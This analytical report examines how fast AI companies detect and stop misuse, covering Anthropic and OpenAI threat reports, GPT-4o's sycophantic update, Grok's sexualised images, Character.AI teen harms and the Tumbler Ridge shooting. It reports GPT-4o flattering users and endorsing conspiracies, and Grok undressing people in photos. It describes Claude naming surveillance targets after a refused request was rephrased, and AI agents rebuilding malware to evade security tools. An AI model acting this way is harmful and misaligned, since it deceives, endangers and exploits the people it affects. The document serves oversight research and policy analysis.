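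The biology case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and banned the associated accounts the same month. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, the best result of the six cases. But the platform was already serving its customers by then, and its operator regained access within days.

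Anthropic took longer to notice another biology case. When it discovered the case in May 2026, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals had apparently been using Claude for several weeks and had exchanged thousands of messages with it. Classifiers had confined this work to older, weaker models, which Anthropic judges gave only limited help.

An AI model may refuse a dangerous request long before anyone at the company acts on it. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead without it. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. So the account had stayed open for about two weeks after a request that should have been a strong signal of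 misuse.

OpenAI doesn't say when it banned the account, but it was checking the campaign's posts by November 28. It may have left the account open on purpose, since it learned a lot about the wider operation from this user, but it doesn't mention choosing to do so.

### When a few months is too long

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted in December 2025 or later, which makes it possible to estimate some of the missing delays. Most of the fake news network's accounts on X date from June and July 2025, so the network had been running for at least four months before the ban. It had produced at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic still describes its action as early because most of them had attracted little attention from real readers.

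That is a reasonable way to judge an influence operation, which needs time to build an audience, but an election can make the same delay too long. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state news outlet, used Claude to produce articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic did not ban the former editor until at least two months after the vote. In Kenya, however, Anthropic acted well before the 2027 general election, removing an account that was attacking the opposition.

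### Who noticed first

The Kenyan investigation started with a tip from OpenAI, which had seen people it had banned return to its platform. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic credits seven to its own detection or investigations and two to tips. The other tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. OpenAI explains how its investigation began for only one of the nine operations in its February and June reports, a pro-Russian campaign about African politics that it investigated after a lead from Meta.

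An AI company can find an operation by itself and still not be the first to see it. In July 2026 Microsoft described attacks on guests' devices through hotel Wi-Fi, two months before Anthropic published its account of the Russian-linked group behind them. ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection, says it identified the group's malware weeks before Anthropic's report. It has a commercial reason to advertise this, and Anthropic may have known about the group for months before publishing.

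The FBI had also warned about the fake law firms in August 2025, six months before the OpenAI report that cites its alert. It is unclear whether OpenAI closed the accounts before or after that warning.

### Some thefts take only hours

Anthropic gives much better figures for how fast attackers worked than for how fast it caught them:

| What the attackers did | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| Went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company | Hours |
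| Went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers | About 34 hours |
| Attacked roughly 30 AI companies | About 4 days |
| Used one stolen key to attack further organisations | About 3 weeks |
| Attacked European political organisations using only stolen keys | A month |

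An access token is a digital pass that lets its holder into an account without a password. The stolen keys are codes that let a customer's software use Claude, so a thief's requests appear to come from that customer. Three weeks is almost 15 times as long as the 34-hour theft, but it may not be how long Anthropic took to notice the misuse. Anthropic doesn't disclose when it first had evidence of the misuse, or whether Anthropic, the key's owner or the thief ended it.

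If a theft takes three hours, a ban the next day can protect only later victims. To protect the first one, the company has to block the requests automatically, as the biology classifier did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has added such blocks to its most capable models for activities such as stealing data in bulk. Anthropic can't block everything that might help a hacker, because people who test the security of their own systems need much of the same help. It therefore runs a verification programme that lets these defenders continue their work.

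The Russian-linked group also used AI to keep its malware hidden. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and, if so, rebuilt it until those products no longer did. The text of Anthropic's report doesn't give a duration for this rebuilding, so it doesn't support a claim that it ran for 130 days. CyberScoop's detailed news account, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, doesn't mention that figure either. Once a security company recognises a piece of malware, attackers normally need time and skilled labour to replace it. Having agents do that work weakens this benefit of discovery.

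Scams usually do their damage more gradually, so even a slow ban can prevent a lot of harm. Over two weeks in April 2026, a network of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users. They sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. No single conversation revealed the deception, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. Anthropic doesn't disclose when the operation started or when it banned the accounts.

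In another romance scam, the scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day, mostly from men in Indonesia, though OpenAI could not verify this. At $2,000 a day, each month of delay in catching them would cost victims about $60,000.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied a much larger set of cases, made up of 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts in the same period, but the researchers chose these because they had enough detail about each one to match its activity to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK.

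Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could have done. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each part is worth up to 33 points. A novice with no bad intentions who stumbles on a working attack tool might get 0 for threat, 30 for Claude's contribution and 25 for possible harm. Adding these gives 55, which is enough to get the case noticed, whereas multiplying them gives 0. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

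The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The average risk score over the whole year was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, making this technique a stronger warning sign than any other.

The espionage group from November 2025 scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because Claude carried out many stages of the attack in sequence with little human help. Monitoring based only on the number of techniques would have given no reason to investigate this group first.

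The study can't show how much misuse Anthropic missed, because it covers only banned accounts. If Anthropic had banned 2,000 hacking accounts that year and missed 500, its catch rate, or recall, would be 80%. If it had missed 50,000, the rate would be under 4%. The 832 accounts in the study could look the same in both cases. The study also doesn't report how long each account was active before the ban, so it can't show whether Anthropic got faster at catching misuse.

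Better detection could also explain part of the rise in risk. In the invented example below, the people misusing the model stay the same, but the company gets better at catching the more dangerous ones.

| | First six months | Second six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts of medium or higher risk | 500 | 500 |
| Share of these caught | 25% | 64% |
| Number caught | 125 | 320 |
| Low-risk accounts | 500 | 500 |
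| Share of these caught | 50% | 50% |
| Number caught | 250 | 250 |
| Medium or higher risk, as a share of all caught | 33% | 56% |

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They also found that users had shifted somewhat from developing malware and phishing toward tasks that imply they are already inside a victim's network, such as listing its accounts. But this comparison uses the same banned accounts, so it could have the same bias.

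Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. There were about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half of the year (33.5/66.5) and 1.28 in the second half (56.1/43.9). If the true mix of users hadn't changed, Anthropic's catch rate for riskier accounts would have had to improve about 2.5 times as much as its rate for the others, which is a lot for six months. AI models also became more capable during the year, so a real increase in risk is plausible.

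Anthropic could test this by applying its current detection methods to records from both halves of the year, if it has kept them. It could also estimate its catch rate from operations that outsiders discover independently. If police, journalists and other companies found 20 operations that had used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned 12 of them, the estimate would be 60%. The true rate would probably be lower, because operations that are easy for outsiders to find may also be easy for Anthropic to find.

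### What the companies gain from publishing

An AI company's threat report can include only operations that the company eventually found, which makes it good publicity. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so even complete dates for them wouldn't give an average delay in catching misuse. The cases are also a small selection. Anthropic published five biology cases, but when it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that security experts largely applauded the report, but that the report lacks broader figures on the scale of misuse.

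A company's commercial interests may also influence which cases it reports. OpenAI's June report covers covert Chinese campaigns against American data centres and false claims that ChatGPT had exposed users' data. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity had spread beyond one platform. In a long section of its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities. These accounts may be accurate, but the space the companies give them is a poor guide to how common or harmful such operations are.

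However, the companies also admit failures in their reports. Anthropic says Claude refused to help a user linked to Chinese police with a surveillance report, then produced guidance naming ten people as targets after the user rephrased the request. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban didn't stop the system's use because it was already installed on local computers. These admissions are more convincing than a general claim of success, because Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them.

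The reports also help other organisations find the same attackers. Anthropic publishes web addresses and other technical traces that security teams can search for in their own records, and Martin considers its analysis more detailed than OpenAI's in this respect. Companies can share such information privately much sooner than they publish it. Publication came about two months after detection for the espionage campaign, four months for the biology platform and a year for the fake news sites, if Anthropic did notice those in September 2025.

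Companies could make future reports much more useful by including when each case of misuse began, when a system first flagged it, when a person first reviewed it and when the ban took effect. Exact dates might help attackers work out what gave them away. Yearly median delays for each type of misuse would reveal much less and still show whether companies were getting faster.

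## What happens when users, victims or journalists notice the harm first?

Public complaints can expose a dangerous AI product within days if people can see the harm and share it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT five days after its release began. Around New Year 2026, journalists reported within a week that the chatbot Grok was undressing people in photographs, though its owner took longer to restrict it. Harm to teenagers who confided in Character.AI's chatbots stayed private much longer and became widely known through a lawsuit eight months after a boy's death.

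### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started to reward the model in training for answers like the ones users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

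The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because this failure was common and must have appeared many times in the smaller one. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and flattering answers score well on that measure.

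Users soon posted examples online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe posts in which ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI gives these dates for its response:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases the update |
| April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
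| April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of what it missed |

OpenAI took three days to recognise the sycophancy in GPT‑4o and then only hours to reduce it. Dai and colleagues consider users' public posts essential, but OpenAI was also watching its own usage data, so it is unclear how much time the posts saved. Even five days meant a lot of exposure, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

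OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. It also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Outsiders might have alerted it sooner. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. The researchers found that this trend could be detected almost as it happened, although, as with rofecoxib, they already knew which trend to look for.

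Around the time OpenAI restored the old model, people on Reddit described users who had apparently developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, so the April update could not be the whole cause and reversing it did not solve the problem. Rolling Stone covered these cases in May and The New York Times in June, but OpenAI did not publish its estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania until October.

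Dai and colleagues suggest that where people complained mattered. Likes and reposts on X showed that thousands of people recognised the flattery, while Reddit threads and magazine features described individual cases, which are easier to dismiss as exceptions. They also give a simpler and probably more important explanation. OpenAI could fix the flattery by going back to the previous week's model, but it had no earlier version known to be safe for someone losing touch with reality.

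### Grok and the undressed photographs

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and also owned the social network X. Grok has an account there, and users can publicly ask it to answer a question or alter an image. On December 29, 2025, according to Newswav, X offered users a feature for editing real photographs. People began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

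Interest exploded on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, separately estimated how many were sexualised:

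| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period covered | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

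Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their estimate is lower partly because it covers only women and they meant it to be conservative. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents about 230 of the 4.6 million, which gives a total of roughly 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither group could measure consent, and some of the adults shown, such as Musk, had wanted the images. But even if only a tenth of the lower estimate of 1.8 million were unwanted, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

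Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok was posting in public, so they knew the total number of images as well as how many were harmful. The estimates are much better evidence than a count of news stories, which doesn't show what share of images were harmful. There is no comparable estimate for Grok's separate app and website, where people made images in private.

X took several steps to restrict the feature:

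- By January 3, complaints had reached the international press. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The account publishes the chatbot's own replies, so it is uncertain whether anyone at the company wrote this.
- On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited image creation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism noted that anyone who paid could still undress people.
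- On January 14, X stopped Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found a week later that it mostly refused requests for bikinis but still made images in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still produced sexual images.

Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day over those nine days. At that rate, it would have posted about a million in the five days between the press reports of January 3 and the first restriction. The problem was already public by then, and X may have had a commercial reason for the delay. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

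### From scandal to ban in eleven months

Governments also noticed quickly. According to TechSpot, France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating by early January, and Indonesia and Malaysia soon announced that they would block Grok.

The European Union already had a law that could apply, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, but Vergnolle was still waiting for its outcome on December 3.

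Meanwhile, the EU wrote a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in images without their consent. Members of the European Parliament called for it in mid-January, as BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reported. Negotiators agreed on it in May, in the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the ban began to apply on December 2.

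The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a company breaks the rule if it provides an AI system built to make such material. It also breaks the rule if it provides a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using it. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

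The required safeguards include measures to correct "observed or reported misuse". This gives a victim's complaint legal weight, because a company that ignores it may no longer be able to argue that its safeguards were adequate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists ways to meet the duty, such as detecting abuse and giving people a way to report it, and makes allowance for makers of open-weight models, who have less control.

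However, the same regulation exempts realistic, partly nude images of adults if they show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The ban would probably not cover many of the images that caused the scandal, because they showed women in bikinis. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that legislators rushed the ban through instead of using the AI Act's review procedure. Even at that speed, eleven months passed between the surge of images and the day the ban began to apply.

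Vergnolle doubts that a new law was the best answer when the EU had yet to enforce the old one. That criticism is fair for X, but the DSA applies only to platforms and search engines, as Tech Policy Press explains, so it doesn't cover stand-alone nudification apps. The new ban also has enforcement problems. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

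### Character.AI and harm that nobody else could see

Character.AI lets people create chatbots that play characters, from video-game heroes to celebrities, and talk to them for as long as they like. Futurism notes that the company always marketed its service as safe for children aged 13 and over.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with its chatbots. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado had died earlier, in November 2023, but her parents did not sue the company over her death until September 2025, 22 months later.

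These conversations were private, and a child who is attached to a chatbot has little reason to complain about it. In drug-safety terms, the deaths are adverse events, which means they followed use of the product but have not been proven to result from it. No court has found Character.AI liable. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that Garcia's case and four related ones settled in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms and without an admission of wrongdoing.

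Counting deaths would have been a slow way to settle the question. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 million teenagers use a chatbot and that 5 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. We would expect 100 deaths a year among the users even if the chatbot were harmless. If it raised the risk by a tenth, we would expect 110. The log-likelihood ratio used in drug monitoring would then be 110 ln 1.1 − 10, or about 0.5. That is far below the threshold of 3.8 in the earlier example, so one year's totals would not reveal the ten extra deaths.

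The conversations themselves are better evidence, because they show how a chatbot replied when a child mentioned suicide. A parent may find them on the child's phone, and a court can order the company to produce its records. That is one reason lawsuits revealed this danger before statistics did. If a case settles before trial, though, the evidence isn't tested in public.

Character.AI introduced a more restrictive model for teenagers in December 2024. Its main change did not come until October 29, 2025, when, under pressure from lawmakers and further lawsuits, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25 and limit their time until then (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025)). Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026.

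On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's announcement, attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were only part of the cause. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs as the first cause, and Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was still losing a lot of money. According to *An Update on Character.ai*, the company hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and planned to close it otherwise.

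### Noticing a harm and acting on it

| | Start | Noticed | Company's response | Time to notice | Time from notice to response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Release on April 24, 2025 | April 27, by OpenAI | New instructions on April 27, old model back by about April 29 | 3 days | Hours to 2 days |
| Grok | New feature on December 29, 2025 | By January 3, in the international press | Restrictions on January 8 or 9 and on January 14 | 5 days at most | 5 to 11 days |
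| Character.AI | Death in February 2024 | October 2024, through a lawsuit | End of open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 | 8 months | 13 months |

The times in the table are measured from different starting points, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Character.AI's time is measured from a death, but the harm that led to it began earlier. The table also doesn't count the partial measures Character.AI took in December 2024.

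Public visibility explains why people noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Grok so much sooner. It doesn't explain why X responded more slowly than OpenAI, since Grok's images were at least as visible as ChatGPT's flattery and more obviously harmful. OpenAI lost little by restoring a model that users already knew, while X had to restrict a feature that was attracting enormous attention. Limiting open-ended conversation meant limiting Character.AI's product.

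Faster discovery would therefore have helped most with Character.AI. If someone had connected the service in early 2024 with harm to teenagers, even the same slow response would have protected them about eight months sooner.

### Pooling users' reports

In June 2025, Dai and colleagues first proposed *aggregated individual reporting*, a way of finding less visible harms. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience with it. The organisation that runs the scheme decides in advance what kind of pattern will lead to action, then pools the reports over time and looks for patterns. An AI company could run a scheme for its own model, and a hospital could run one for a product it buys. A regulator or charity could also run one from outside.

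The proposal differs from other ways of collecting reports mainly in its second step, which pools reports about one system to find patterns. Incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, and a bug bounty normally treats each report as a separate fault to fix. Dai and colleagues compare two American schemes to show why pooling matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply, but they know of no case in which the pattern of complaints led the bureau to act. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System is used to find side effects that people report unusually often. When doctors noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, researchers used the system's reports to establish that the risk was concentrated in young men.

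The people who send in reports are not a fair sample of users. Suppose that a group makes up a share *u* of a chatbot's users and sends a share *s* of the reports. Then

*s*/*u* = (group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate) × (group's reporting rate ÷ average reporting rate)

where the reporting rate is the share of harms that people report. If teenagers are 10% of users but send 40% of the reports, the left side is 4. They may suffer four times the average rate of harm, or they may suffer no more than anyone else and report it four times as readily, perhaps after a television programme about chatbots.

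An investigator can still learn something by setting a limit on how uneven reporting could plausibly be. If teenagers are at most twice as likely as average to report a harm, their harm rate must be at least twice the average. Dai and colleagues describe a statistical test that uses assumptions like this to check for such a gap as reports arrive. The result is reliable only if the assumed limit holds, and publicity can push reporting past it. A warning letter, for example, more than doubled the reporting of muscle damage from a statin. The calculation also needs *u*, which outside bodies can rarely get from an AI company.

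Selection is a bigger problem for harms the user doesn't recognise. People who believe a chatbot's delusional claims will not report them, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated such conversations more favourably than average. Dai and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that friends and relatives could report too, and that a report could describe weeks of conversations instead of a single bad answer. For example, a user's partner might report that the chatbot has been calling the user a "chosen one" for a fortnight.

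Even a very low reporting rate could reveal harm sooner than lawsuits do. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1,000 people a year and only 2% of their families reported it, there would be 20 reports a year, and the third would arrive after about eight weeks. Three similar reports collected in one place would justify a closer look. By comparison, Garcia's lawsuit brought her son's death to wide attention eight months after he died. This estimate assumes that families know where to report and that somebody groups the reports correctly.

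People may also try to manipulate the results. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews, and a competitor or political campaign could do the same to an AI model. A company can check reports against its own logs. If it receives 2,500 reports, checks a random 100 and finds that 20 match real conversations, it can estimate that about 500 are authentic (roughly 300 to 700). An outside body has no logs, so it would have to ask for transcripts, which people can forge.

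Checking the logs can't show whether a user provoked the answer on purpose. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes someone who, during the GPT-4o episode, pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. The fault was still real, since someone who was ill could have received the same answer. Such a report is good evidence that a model can do harm, but not of how often it does, so a reporting scheme should record provoked failures without counting them as injuries.

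Pooled reports would have added little in Grok's case, because X could already see the images on its own network. A company that runs its own reporting scheme can also ignore the results or keep them secret, while outside schemes often run out of money. In one of the better examples, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm as a result. Dai and colleagues know of no scheme in mainstream use for an AI system that meets their full definition, so the approach's resistance to bias and manipulation remains largely untested.

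## Once a dangerous use is found, can it be stopped?

An AI company can often stop a dangerous use on its own servers within hours or days of deciding to act. It has much less power over the person responsible, who can open another account or switch to another model. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations had raised concern about violence, and eight months later that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The developer of an open-weight model can't even ban a user, because it doesn't know who is running a copy.

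### What each remedy can do

| Remedy | What it can stop | Speed | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban an account | One user's access | Within the month in Anthropic's virology case | The user returns or moves to another model |
| Add a classifier | One kind of request, from every user | Immediate once it is running | It misses disguised requests and blocks some harmless ones |
| Retrain the model | A behaviour, in every copy the company runs | Slower, because the new version needs testing | It can create new faults |
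| Withdraw a feature or model | All use of it | About a day for GPT-4o | Harmless users lose it too, so the company may hesitate |
| Warn the victim | Harm that the victim can still prevent | One day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents | The company must know who the victim is |
| Tell the police | Crimes outside the company's product | No published figures | Police may not act, or may detain someone harmless |

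Bans and classifiers partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A banned user who returns still has to get past the classifier, and a user who disguises each request may still lose the account when staff review its history. Retraining can correct the model itself, but rushing it is risky because a change meant as an improvement can cause new problems, as when a training change by OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter users in April 2025.

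An AI company can warn victims only if it can identify them. OpenAI knew which company its agents had attacked. Anthropic could see that a network of dating apps was deceiving at least 25,000 people, but it may have had no way to contact them because they were the apps' customers.

### Banned users come back

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles a suspected violent user. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. If they decide the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI may close the account and the person's other accounts, and try to prevent new ones. The user can appeal.

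Preventing new accounts is difficult. The operator of the virology platform regained access to Claude within days, and OpenAI has seen people return after a ban. Suppose a company takes *d* days to catch a user each time, and the user takes *r* days to get back in. The user then has access for this share of the time:

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

If it takes 30 days to catch a user (*d*) and the user takes 3 days to return (*r*), the user has access 91% of the time. Catching the user in 15 days lowers that only to 83%, while making the return take 30 days lowers it to 50%. A company could slow returns by requiring an identity document for every new account, but everyone else would lose some privacy too.

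Some users also divide their work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding operations that seemed to do this. A returning influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that were apparently meant for other models that generate video. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos, and the video generator's owner might see only an ordinary request. If OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, the operation could still use the video generator unless OpenAI warned the generator's owner.

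### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them children, and then died by suicide, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about the ChatGPT account linked to a mass shooter in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*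 (2026) reports that the conversations had raised alarm about possible violent intentions and that staff had considered a referral.

British Columbia gives a more damaging account in a lawsuit it filed in California in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had also refused to give the province the conversations. Days later, an article described alleged exchanges between the shooter and ChatGPT about gun violence, which shocked the province's attorney general (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*).

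In either version of events, OpenAI had a signal about eight months before the attack, so a more sensitive classifier would not have made the difference. The company responded only by ending the shooter's access to one account. The shooter opened a second one, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed. O'Leary says the company discovered it only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

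The old referral rule was poorly suited to a warning this early. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, and someone only starting to think about violence may not yet have chosen a date or target.

O'Leary describes several changes:

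- OpenAI may now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag violence.

O'Leary writes that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. But the policy OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires an "imminent and credible risk", so its staff must now be reading "imminent" much more loosely. Outsiders can't tell how loosely from the published wording.

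The date of the rule change also matters, because if the new criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had flagged earlier and might have found this one in time. O'Leary says OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. Global News repeatedly asked for the exact date of the changes and got no answer. Solomon asked for a review of earlier flags in March. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), the minister wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP.

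British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call might have done so, depending on what the police would have done with the information and whether they could lawfully have intervened. A referral would at least have given them eight months to try. Victims' families and survivors make a similar argument in 37 other lawsuits, seven filed in April and 30 around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

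Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly and set up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

OpenAI took longer to change what ChatGPT tells people about violence. On October 30, more than eight months after the shooting, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end a conversation with someone fixated on hurting another person. ChatGPT would also give users under 18 less practical information about weapons. These limits apply even if no reviewer notices the user.

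### The danger of reporting innocent people

A company that fears another Tumbler Ridge may report too many people. Novelists, frightened people and teenagers making bad jokes all write about violence, and very few of them will attack anyone.

OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, so this was roughly one referral for every five million users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the first half of the year, or about 700 a day, compared with just over two referrals a day for violence. An image of abuse can be illegal in itself, and software can match it to a known file, but a reviewer who reads a violent conversation has to judge what the user will do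 next.

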